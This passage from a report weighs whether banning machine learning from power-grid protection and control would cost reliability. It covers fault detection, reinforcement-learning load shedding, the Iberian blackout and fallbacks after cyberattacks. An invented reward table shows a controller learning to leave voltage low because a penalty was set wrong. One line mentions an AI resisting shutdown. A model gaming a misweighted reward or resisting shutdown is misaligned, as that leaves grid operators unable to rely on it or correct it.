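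*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) reports that only 16 percent of the studies in the same review used real-world data, and fewer than 2 percent released their code or models. More than half omitted the rate at which they sampled the waveforms. Other researchers therefore can't check most of the near-perfect results, or tell whether a method scored higher than another because it was better or because its task was easier.

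The framework paper includes a rare direct comparison of ML and conventional methods, though for locating faults rather than detecting them. The comparison uses the same 9,022 simulated episodes. The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the line's length, after 20 and 50 milliseconds of measurements.

| Method | Relays used | 20 ms | 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ML method | All eight | 10.2% | 9.9% |
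| Best ML method | Two, one at each end | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Conventional | Two, one at each end | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Best ML method | One | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Conventional | One | 41.9% | 10.9% |

With measurements from both ends of a 100-kilometre line, the conventional method would have an average error of less than 3 kilometres, and the best ML method almost 20. The comparison favours the conventional methods because they were given the line's true electrical properties and the correct fault type, and because their figures use a single estimate per fault, taken after the current had settled. But when the team recalculated the two-ended conventional estimate for every window, as it did for ML, the error was still only 5.4 percent at 20 milliseconds.

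Machine learning did better than conventional protection only when there was a single relay and very little time. That advantage matters for a relay that has to select a zone within 20 milliseconds, but not for a crew looking for a damaged insulator, who can wait another 30 milliseconds.

Oelhaf and colleagues also tested ML on degraded measurements. Current sensors can saturate during severe faults and distort the waveform. Under the worst conditions tested, the average error of the best ML fault locator rose from 10.2 to 24.4 percent. When the task was to identify the type of fault, heavy noise lowered the score of gradient-boosted trees from 0.745 to 0.274, while a neural network stayed above 0.95. A detector's results on clean data therefore don't show how it will perform on degraded data. The researchers did not degrade the measurements for the conventional methods, so it remains unclear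 whether those methods or ML would lose more accuracy.

A few studies use real recordings. The scoping review describes a detector for high-resistance faults that achieved high accuracy on data from a real 20-kilovolt network. It also describes a CNN tested on recordings from the Finnish grid that included fewer than 200 real events. Another group trained a classifier on recordings from a 230-kilovolt substation and on simulations, and reported that it worked well on events it had not been trained on. These studies are better evidence than simulation alone, but researchers already know that most recordings contain an event, whereas a relay spends nearly all its time on a line where nothing is wrong.

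One of the more practical results came from combining the two approaches. In a Vietnamese study that the review describes, a distance relay estimated the location of a fault on a 118.5-kilometre line, and a small neural network corrected the estimate. When the researcher replayed simulated faults through a commercial relay, the correction reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.42 percent of the line's length, or by about 600 metres. This would shorten a crew's search, and the relay could still trip without the neural network.

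### Conventional ways to catch weak faults

If ML were excluded from relays, utilities could still use several conventional techniques to address the faults that the 600-ampere setting misses. A fair comparison would test ML against the best permitted alternative, which includes each of these techniques.

A ground-fault relay adds the currents in the three phases. On a healthy line with evenly divided load they cancel out, so the sum is close to zero even when each phase carries 500 amperes. If a broken wire leaks 40 amperes into the soil, the sum is about 40, and a relay set at 30 would trip. But household load doesn't divide evenly among the phases. If the normal imbalance reaches 50 amperes on a busy evening, the utility has to set the relay above that, and the relay will miss the broken wire. A wire on dry sand or asphalt may leak less than one ampere, which is too little for any practical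 setting of this relay to detect.

Utilities in fire-prone areas can also switch relays to faster and more sensitive settings in dry or windy weather. A relay at the head of a distribution line normally trips after a delay, so that a fuse closer to the fault can blow first and disconnect only a few customers. Cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds reduces the energy released at the fault by 80 percent if the current stays the same, which makes a fire less likely. However, a fault that would have cut off 20 customers behind a fuse may now black out all 1,000 on the line. Faster tripping also doesn't help if the fault current stays below the level that trips the relay.

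Another method detects the break before the wire lands. Sensors along the line compare voltages many times a second, and fixed rules identify the pattern that a broken conductor produces. A wire 9 metres above the ground takes about 1.4 seconds to fall (√(2 × 9 ÷ 9.8)). If the sensors, communications and breaker together take less than a second, the wire is dead when it reaches the ground. This method requires many sensors and a fast, reliable network, so it costs far more than changing a setting. A learned detector might be cheaper if it could detect the break using the existing sensors.

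On transmission lines, travelling-wave relays compete with ML on speed. A fault sends a sharp electrical wave along the line in both directions at close to the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the fault is 30 kilometres from one end of a 100-kilometre line, the wave reaches that end after 0.100 milliseconds and the other after 0.233. The difference of 0.133 milliseconds gives the location as (100 − 300 × 0.133) ÷ 2, or 30 kilometres. A one-microsecond clock error shifts the result by only 150 metres.

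According to the scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues, travelling-wave methods are more accurate than impedance-based ones, especially for high-resistance faults. They are still limited because a fault that begins when the voltage is near zero produces only a weak wave, and the branches of a distribution line send back echoes that are hard to tell apart. ML may be more useful on those branched lines than on the transmission lines that most of the detailed tests simulate.

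Conventional equipment can also deal with weak current from inverters. A differential relay compares the current at the two ends of a line, so it doesn't need a large fault current. Grid operators can also require new inverters to supply current in a form that existing relays can detect. Both remedies take time and money, particularly on older lines without a communication link, but they weaken the claim that a grid with many inverters needs ML protection.

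### Alerting crews and tripping breakers

Under a shutdown-only exclusion, a machine-learning detector may only send alerts, and the reliability lost depends on how quickly the fault causes harm.

Early-stage faults are the easiest case. A cracked insulator or a branch that brushes a wire may cause brief sparks for days or weeks before the line fails. A learned detector that recognises the sparks can alert a repair crew without having to trip anything. Neither a shutdown-only exclusion nor a control exclusion reduces reliability here, or in locating faults that a relay has already cleared. These uses also tolerate errors better, because a false alarm wastes a crew's time rather than cutting power to a neighbourhood.

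Only an automatic trip is fast enough for short circuits with large currents. But conventional relays already detect most of these faults, and no result from Oelhaf's group shows that ML would detect them more reliably than a properly set relay. On present evidence, excluding AI sacrifices little reliability in detecting these faults.

A live wire on the ground is the intermediate case, and the one where a ban on letting machine learning trip breakers could lead to deaths. A dispatcher who gets an alert could open the breaker about a minute later, which may save a passer-by. But if the wire lands in dry grass, a fire may start long before the dispatcher reads the alert.

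Suppose a utility has 50 broken-wire faults a year that its present relays miss. A machine learning detector would catch 40 of them with 200 false alarms, and better conventional settings would catch 30 with 200 false trips. If machine learning may only send alerts, the utility can use the conventional settings to trip and the detector to warn about the other 10 wires. Because of the exclusion, those 10 wires stay live for a minute or more instead of a fraction of a second. If the conventional settings would catch only 10 faults, 30 wires would stay live that long. A utility in a rainy region might accept either delay, but both might reasonably be unacceptable in dry hills, where a live wire is more likely to start a fire.

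Those numbers are invented, and a field trial would have to replace them with measurements of the faults ML catches, the faults the best conventional settings catch, and the false trips each causes on the same lines. The scoping review calls for pilot projects with utilities for much the same reason. A utility can run a pilot safely by connecting the detector to live measurements but not to the breaker, and recording when the detector would have tripped it.

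Such a trial would settle the question of false trips fairly quickly. If a detector ran on 100 lines for a year without a false indication, the utility could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per 100 lines a year. If those lines had 200 ordinary faults and the detector caught them all, the utility could be equally confident that its miss rate was below 1.5 percent. Broken wires are much rarer. If the detector caught all five that occurred, that would show only that its miss rate for broken wires was probably below 45 percent, so the utility would also need staged tests in which engineers drop live wires on soil, grass and asphalt. A shutdown-only exclusion would allow all of this work, because the detector never controls the breaker.

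## Whether learned controllers keep grids and plants more stable

A control exclusion would bar ML from adjusting equipment in normal operation as well as from tripping it. How much this would reduce reliability depends on whether learned controllers hold voltages, frequencies and industrial processes steadier than conventional ones do. In simulated emergencies, learned controllers often beat the simple rules that utilities use today. On real equipment, developers have mostly reported energy savings rather than greater stability. The worst European blackout in two decades had causes that conventional automation could have addressed.

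### How a controller learns to shed load

Most research on learned control uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. One well-studied task is stopping a voltage collapse by disconnecting some customers (load shedding).

Suppose a short circuit occurs near the town on a hot afternoon. A relay clears it in a tenth of a second, but the dip in voltage has already stalled thousands of air-conditioner motors. Stalled motors draw several times their normal current, which keeps the voltage low for seconds after the fault is cleared. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that US utilities have experienced this delayed recovery. If the voltage stays low long enough, other equipment disconnects and the outage can spread.

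Utilities widely rely on under-voltage load shedding in such emergencies, according to *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In its simplest form, a relay disconnects a fixed block of customers, say 50 MW, if the voltage stays below 85 percent of normal for half a second. The relay measures voltage only at its own location and sheds the same block whether the town needs to lose 20 MW or 80 MW.

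The RL controller in the 2022 paper observes the voltage at many points on the grid and the percentage of load still connected at each place where it can shed load. It then chooses how much to shed and where, and chooses again as the voltage changes. Engineers write the reward, which is the score the controller is trained to maximise, and the controller learns the rule that links observations to actions.

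In an invented example, the score loses 1 point for each megawatt shed and 20 points for each tenth of a second of low voltage. The last column shows the result if engineers set the voltage penalty at 0.1 points instead.

| Strategy | Load shed | Low voltage lasts | Score with a 20-point penalty | Score with a 0.1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then shed a fixed block | 50 MW | 1 second | −250 | −51 |
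| Shed more at once | 70 MW | 0.2 seconds | −110 | −70.2 |
| Shed too little | 30 MW | 10 seconds | −2,030 | −40 |

The controller learns to act early with the 20-point penalty, but with the 0.1-point penalty it learns to leave the town at low voltage for ten seconds because that scores best. A simulated fault would quickly reveal this mistake, which nobody would find by reading the trained network.

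The controller learns in a simulator. One method, augmented random search, makes a small random change to the controller's parameters, simulates a fault with that change and with its opposite, and moves the parameters towards whichever scored better. After many thousands of simulated faults, the controller has a policy that maps what it observes to what it does.

Much of the expected benefit comes from coordination. Relays that act separately may shed too much load in one area and too little in another. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that separate learned controllers have the same problem. A central controller avoids this problem, but it needs measurements from across the grid and a fast link to every place where it sheds load. It can therefore fail in ways that a local relay can't.

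Automatic load shedding counts as protection, so even a shutdown-only exclusion would probably bar an RL controller from doing it.

### Emergency control at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, and Google produced some of the best-known results on load shedding. PNNL (2019) announced that, in a test environment, an early version of the system could cut the number of customers affected in an emergency by 20 to 65 percent and shorten recovery by 16 percent on average.

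The project that followed ran from August 2019 to November 2022. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes tests on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses and then on a 20,000-bus model of a real system. Buses are the points in a grid model where lines, generators and loads meet. The utility PacifiCorp supplied more than 1,000 snapshots of actual grid conditions. The team also built a hybrid that could switch between the learned controller and rule-based control, and tested it on 110 versions of the Texas grid.

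PNNL reports that, in evaluations on PacifiCorp's models and data, the controller responded about 20 percent faster than "today's industrial application" and achieved a 70 percent improvement in tripped generator output, which presumably means that it disconnected much less generation. The published summary doesn't describe the controller operating PacifiCorp's equipment. PNNL also says the technology can cut emergency action from minutes to seconds. That comparison is fair for a dispatcher working through a procedure, but under-voltage relays already act within seconds.

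Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest numbers in *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*. They tested learned control in 56,000 scenarios on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. The learned control shed 26 percent less load on average than existing rule-based control and did better in 99.7 percent of scenarios. Unlike a fuel saving, this would make the grid more reliable, since fewer customers would lose power in the same emergency.

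The other 0.3 percent is about 170 scenarios. They hardly matter if the learned controller just shed a few megawatts too many, but if it let the voltage collapse in even ten of them, a utility might reasonably prefer the rule that sheds more load every time. We can't tell which of these happened from an average reduction in load shed.

The comparison with existing rules also leaves out better conventional methods. One is model predictive control, which uses the grid's equations to predict the effects of possible actions, takes the first step of the best plan and then recalculates. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, another paper from the PNNL group, reports that its learned controller outperformed model predictive control on a standard 300-bus test system. This is better evidence for ML than beating fixed blocks, because excluding AI from control would still permit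 model predictive control. However, the result comes from a simulation of a fairly small grid, run by the developers of the learned method.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover other tasks, and their results are less decisive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained a controller to set generator outputs so that the grid survives a series of failures. The table gives the percentage of simulated episodes that each strategy won.

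| Strategy | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Every generator at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Every generator at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random outputs | 52.0% | 51.7% |

On the larger grid, the learned controller beat a fixed strategy of running every generator at half power by 0.8 percentage points. The researchers tested the controller in 1,000 episodes, and if they tested the fixed strategy in as many, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Unlike the fixed strategies, which each did well on only one grid, the learned controller worked on both. But no grid operator runs every generator at half power regardless of demand, so the study provides little evidence about how ML compares with conventional dispatch.

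Other researchers want to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them, which redirects power without paying any generator to change its output. A large grid has too many possible combinations of switches for anyone to check them all. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted the approach of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead through possible moves. In their simulations, pure reinforcement learning was "not sufficient". An effective controller also needed rules of thumb from power engineering, a simple binary reward and observations restricted to the loads on the lines.

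This is one of the more promising uses of ML, because there is often no conventional alternative. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, observe that operators underuse such switching partly because their software doesn't usually analyse it. A control exclusion would still let a learned program suggest a switching plan, as long as a person decided whether to carry it out. Operators often have minutes to make that decision during an overload, but not during a voltage collapse.

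*PowerZooJax*, a benchmark published in September 2026, measures efficiency and reliability separately. In its voltage task, six controllers share a grid and earn a reward for reducing the energy lost in its lines. They are scored separately on the number of buses whose voltage leaves the safe band, from 94 to 106 percent of normal. A controller that cut losses by 5 percent but left that number unchanged would save energy without making the grid more stable. The benchmark also includes a conventional controller for comparison, which adjusts each flexible load according to the voltage at that load's location.

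### Learned controllers on real equipment

The best-known deployments are in cooling. Google DeepMind announced in 2018 that its software was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres, after an earlier version had only advised operators. Every five minutes, the software chose the settings predicted to use the least energy. Over about nine months, energy savings relative to a historical baseline rose from 12 percent to around 30 percent. The local control system checked each instruction against limits set by operators, who could return to conventional rules at any time.

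In 2022, DeepMind and the building-equipment supplier Trane Technologies reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent in their own live experiments with a learned cooling controller at two commercial sites. The experiments show that a learned controller can run real machinery within limits and use less energy, but they don't show that the cooling failed less often. Excluding ML from these systems would raise electricity bills, but so far there is little reason to think it would cause more breakdowns.

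A trial by Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial controls, offers more direct evidence on stability. In early 2022 the company's RL algorithm ran part of a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because the existing automatic methods couldn't handle the process. According to Yokogawa and the plant's owner, the algorithm kept the liquid level steady and the product within specification as the weather changed. The owner adopted it permanently in 2023 and reported about 40 percent less steam use than under manual control.

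The learned controller did a job that the plant's conventional automation had not managed, so excluding AI from control would have returned the work to people. However, the companies compared it with manual control, and a different conventional design might also have worked. They presented the algorithm as a way of operating valves, not as a replacement for the plant's emergency shutdown system, so excluding AI only from shutdown systems would not have affected it.

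The most cited deployment on an electricity grid is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. From late 2019, developers ran a reinforcement learning program in the provincial grid company's control centre, where it received new data every five minutes and calculated settings to correct voltages and reduce line losses. Their published evaluation used calculations based on snapshots of the actual grid. This is more realistic than testing on a synthetic grid, but calculated corrections are weaker evidence than voltages measured after the equipment was adjusted. A program that receives data every five minutes is also far too slow to stop a collapse that takes seconds.

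### What caused the Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a test of the claim that modern grids need ML to stay stable. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, for up to 16 hours in some regions. Solar and wind plants were supplying much of the power, and the grid collapsed too fast for people to stop it. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

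The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while equipment that supplies it, such as long, lightly loaded power lines, raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

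From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced. If a solar farm produces 500 MW and absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power, it will absorb only 60 megavars when its output falls to 300 MW. The 40 megavars it no longer absorbs raise the voltage on the surrounding grid.

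At 12:32:57, high voltage tripped a transformer near Granada and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces in the two seconds after that. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and their whole system collapsed within seconds.

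ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies several conditions that let this happen. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little or no margin before generators disconnected. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements. Power Magazine adds that some tripped below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, so these were false trips by conventional equipment.

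Staff also manually switched Spain's shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and could not reconnect them in time.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), puts more of the blame on generators. It argued that its reactors worked correctly and that such static devices can't replace the continuous control that power stations were required to provide. The operator has an interest in that conclusion, and the panel counted manual switching among the causes. But both it and the panel describe a shortage of equipment that responded automatically to voltage.

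### Which remedies need machine learning

None of the main remedies requires a trained model. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the recommended solutions "already technologically deployable". The table lists the panel's main recommendations, as Power Magazine reports them, with a conventional way to carry out each one.

| Problem | Recommended remedy | A conventional way to do it |
|---|---|---|
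| Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Make them respond to voltage | A formula in the plant's controller |
| Staff switched reactors by hand | Switch them automatically | A voltage threshold and a time delay |
| Normal voltages came close to the disconnection level | Keep the 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts | A lower operating limit |
| Plants disconnected too early | Check their protection settings | A comparison with the written requirements |
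| Oscillations disturbed the grid | Monitor and damp them | Fast sensors and properly tuned stabilisers |

A renewable plant can follow a very simple formula. It might absorb 10 megavars for every kilovolt above 410, regardless of how much power it is producing, so it would absorb 50 megavars at 415 kilovolts. The plant then counteracts a rise in voltage instead of adding to it.

Automatic reactors need more care, because a badly chosen rule could switch them in and out with each oscillation. The slower oscillation that day had a frequency of 0.2 hertz, so each swing lasted five seconds. If the average voltage is below the threshold for connecting the reactors, a swing raises the voltage above that threshold for less than 2.5 seconds at a time. A four-second delay would therefore prevent the swings from triggering the reactors, but still connect them early in the 76 seconds between 12:32:00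 and the losses near Badajoz. Reactors alone might not have prevented the cascade, but the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive reserves could have, according to Power Magazine.

The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, although some people blamed the blackout on a lack of it. Where frequency is the problem, batteries can respond within a fraction of a second using conventional logic. An engineer might set a 100 MW battery to raise its output in proportion to the drop in frequency, so that it supplies 40 MW when frequency is 0.2 hertz low and its full output at 0.5 hertz low. The inverter needs only a frequency measurement and that ratio.

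The changes in Spain since the blackout suggest that rules and incentives had been the larger obstacle. When the blackout happened, renewable plants were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control, according to industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy. Spain changed the rule in June 2025, and plants began following real-time voltage instructions from the grid operator on 17 March 2026. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts that could provide the service had qualified by late October. The regulator also found that the operator was scheduling fewer gas-fired power stations to manage voltage.

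ML could still have helped. Neither the grid operator nor the local networks could monitor most rooftop solar panels, and a model like the one the British operator uses could have estimated their output. A detector trained on high-speed measurements might have warned earlier that the grid was becoming fragile. But a warning at 12:31 would have been useful only if operators had equipment that could respond within about a minute, and much of the equipment was manual or not required to respond.

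The Iberian blackout shows that a grid with a great deal of solar power can fail because it lacks ordinary automation. A utility in that position would lose very little from a control exclusion until it had installed the conventional equipment. But one blackout doesn't rule out that future grids will need learned control. As the number of batteries and inverters grows, simple local formulas may begin to work against each other, and a controller that coordinates thousands of these devices might do better.

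### Learning from emergencies that rarely happen

A reinforcement learning controller needs many examples to learn from, and real grids provide few emergencies. Cassiadoro and colleagues list this shortage among the reasons control rooms have adopted so little of the research. Utilities' records consist almost entirely of normal operation, and researchers lack realistic data on how protective schemes behave in a crisis. The grid's layout also keeps changing, so a model fitted to last year's grid may not suit this year's. Cassiadoro and colleagues concluded in 2021 that AI could assist operators but could not replace existing real-time applications.

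Testing a learned controller is as hard as training it. As with learned fault detectors, a trial on live measurements would soon reveal needless operations but provide little evidence about rare events. To be 95 percent confident that its controller would mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 serious voltage emergencies, a utility would need to see it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. In a region with one such emergency every five years, that would take 1,500 years.

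Supporters of ML reply that simulators can supply the missing emergencies, which is a good but incomplete answer. Huang and colleagues' 56,000 scenarios are far more than any dispatcher will face. If a controller handled that many without failing, its failure rate on scenarios of that kind would very probably be below 1 in 18,000. Simulation also lets engineers test faults they could never risk on a live grid.

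Simulators are limited because they contain only what their builders knew about. A model of Spain's grid built in early 2025 from the written rules would have shown solar farms staying connected at voltages where some of them actually tripped. It would also have had little information about rooftop panels. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that even after the blackout, investigators could not explain every disconnection, partly because some plant owners had no fault records.

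Cassiadoro and colleagues describe an older European example. A switch opened inside a substation and split the substation in two. This overloaded several lines, and within 20 seconds the grid had broken into two islands. Engineers knew this could happen, but their studies left it out because their planning models did not represent such switches. A controller trained on those models would never have encountered such an event in training.

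The load-shedding controllers were also limited by their one main action, disconnecting customers, which designers chose because they expected low voltage. In Spain the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines. More training would not have helped a learned controller that could not switch reactors or control solar farms, because it would have had no useful action to take.

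Rare emergencies are a reason for caution about every kind of controller, including conventional logic and human operators. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that shed load when frequency fell. These worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because their designers had not planned for a cascade driven by high voltage. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that an operator may go an entire career without performing some emergency tasks. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the country's process for restoring power.

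An engineer can work out in advance what a frequency relay will do at any frequency, even if the action turns out to be useless, but a neural network may do something harmful in a situation that nobody tested.

Developers can reduce this risk by varying the simulator. They could give each simulated solar farm a different and sometimes wrong trip setting, remove measurements at random, and change the grid's layout between episodes, so that the controller learns not to rely on any one version of the grid. They should then test it on a type of emergency they left out of training. The Iberian collapse would be a good choice. Developers could train a controller without any high-voltage cascades, give it control of the reactors and solar farms, and compare its performance on the Iberian sequence with that of the voltage formula and the four-second reactor rule.

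## What paths without AI have delivered in emergencies, and what they must be worth

There appears to be no public record of an emergency in which anyone had to switch off an ML system that was running a grid or a large plant. The closest evidence comes from emergencies in which operators lost conventional automation, through attacks in Ukraine, the Middle East and Poland and through a mistake at Facebook. These cases show what a fallback can do and how it can fail, but not how likely AI is to make one necessary.

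### Manual switching in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written with the security training organisation SANS, reconstructs the attack. The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. That day they locked operators out of their workstations and used the companies' own control software to open breakers at at least 27 substations.

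The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so an operator who regained a workstation still couldn't close a breaker from the control room. They wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. In at least one company they reprogrammed a backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose electricity too.

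Field staff went to the substations, switched equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. Closing a breaker by hand doesn't require a network or a working control room, so the attackers could not block it remotely. This is the clearest example among the four cases of an independent path that worked.

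The staff had a fairly easy version of the task, however, because the attack hit local distribution networks while the rest of the Ukrainian grid was still running. They only had to reconnect customers to a working supply, without restarting power stations or balancing a whole country's generation and demand. E-ISAC rates the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's customers.

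Manual switching also becomes harder on a larger or more automated grid. Suppose a utility has 30 crews, and each needs an hour to reach a substation and close its breakers. They could restore 30 substations in an hour, but 600 would take 20 hours. Keeping one person at each of the 600 around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, would then require 1,800 people a day. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. Two months after the attack, CISA reported in an alert that the three Ukrainian companies were still running under constrained operations.

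### The Triton attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system at a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant. The system used conventional logic and was the kind of equipment that a shutdown-only exclusion is meant to preserve. According to the indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed their malware, Triton, to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the plant down twice.

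The safety system responded as its designers intended when it detected something wrong, but it detected the Triton malware only because the malware contained bugs, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Triton was designed to give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, which would have let them keep it from acting in an emergency, when lives might have depended on it.

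Redundancy offered little protection. Each of the plant's safety controllers had three processors that voted on every output, but all three ran the same logic, so an attacker who changed that logic could make them all produce the same wrong output. Conventional equipment is therefore also vulnerable to common-cause failure.

A simple physical key switch on the controller could have helped more. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security company, notes that someone had left the switch in the position that permits program changes. If it had been in the normal running position, the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the logic.

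Dragos also reports that safety systems are often less separate from the ordinary controls than they should be. Many plants connect both to the same network to save wiring and let operators see the safety sensors' readings on their usual screens. An intruder who reaches the control network can then attack the safety system directly. The FBI reports that the attackers at this plant moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system. If a plant excluded ML from its safety system but kept such a connection, an attacker, human or AI, could still block its shutdown path.

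The case doesn't show that such attacks are easy. Dragos considered a forced shutdown much more likely than physical damage, because causing damage requires detailed knowledge of the process, and other layers of protection would usually limit the harm. But after the August attack, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded, so a well-documented emergency plan can also help intruders.

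### Facebook's repair tools

Facebook disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021 because of a maintenance error. According to the company (Facebook, 2021), someone issued a command to check the spare capacity of the network linking its data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. An automatic audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

A conventional protective rule then made the outage worse. Facebook has servers that provide the addresses other computers need to reach it. Engineers had programmed these servers to withdraw their own addresses if they couldn't reach a data centre, since that usually means the local connection is faulty. When the whole network went down, the servers at every site withdrew their addresses at once, even though they still worked. Protection engineers would call these false trips with a common cause. The rule made sense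 for a single faulty site but did serious harm when every site followed it together, much as the plants that disconnected during the Iberian blackout each made the voltage worse for the others.

Facebook had a separate network for reaching its equipment in an emergency, but that was down as well, and the company doesn't explain why. Many of its repair tools depended on the address system that had just failed. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security designed to keep out intruders slowed them down. The hardware was also designed to be difficult to modify. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

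Facebook's engineers needed the failed system to repair it, which is the kind of circular dependence that worries people about AI in the grid. A utility could face the same problem if an ML system checked staff identities, filtered alarms or planned the restoration of power. However, Facebook's engineers faced a passive fault, and no turbine or chemical reactor needed their attention while they travelled. The case shows how easily people overlook such a dependence, but it provides no evidence about an AI that resists being switched off.

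Practice helped with the second half of the recovery. The power use of individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers brought the load back gradually, using their experience from regular "storm" drills that take a data centre or a whole region offline. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole network, a drill that might have revealed the problem with the emergency access. A utility that practises switching off one ML tool at a time could miss the same kind of shared dependence.

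### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the attackers' aim as purely destructive.

At the wind and solar farms, they disabled the controllers that connect each site to the distribution company. The companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating, evidently because the local equipment didn't need the remote link. This independence is easy to overlook because nobody has to activate it, and a utility could lose it by moving local decisions to a central ML system.

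The attackers also reached some of the conventional protection. In two cases they used a built-in account with a default password to delete files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart. If a fault had occurred there, other relays would have had to clear it. A rule against ML would have made no difference, but the relays would have disabled the built-in account automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

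Sources disagree about how close Poland came to a serious outage. The Record reports that a senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating. The minister's figure roughly matches the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two plants, so he may have been thinking mainly of that plant. The attackers tried to erase data across the organisation's computers there, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. Many products of this kind use ML, although CERT Polska doesn't specify whether this one did. If it did, ML helped to protect the plant without controlling any of its equipment.

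The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did more physical harm. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how the attackers stopped the industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

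The saved copies were the fallback here, and they worked because the attackers hadn't corrupted them. The operators were also lucky that the recovery succeeded, because they began it at about 7:30 a.m. and the attackers remained active in the network until after 10. Maintenance was under way, so plant staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. Operators dealing with a faulty ML controller might be just as unsure of the cause, so they need a fallback they can use before they diagnose the fault.

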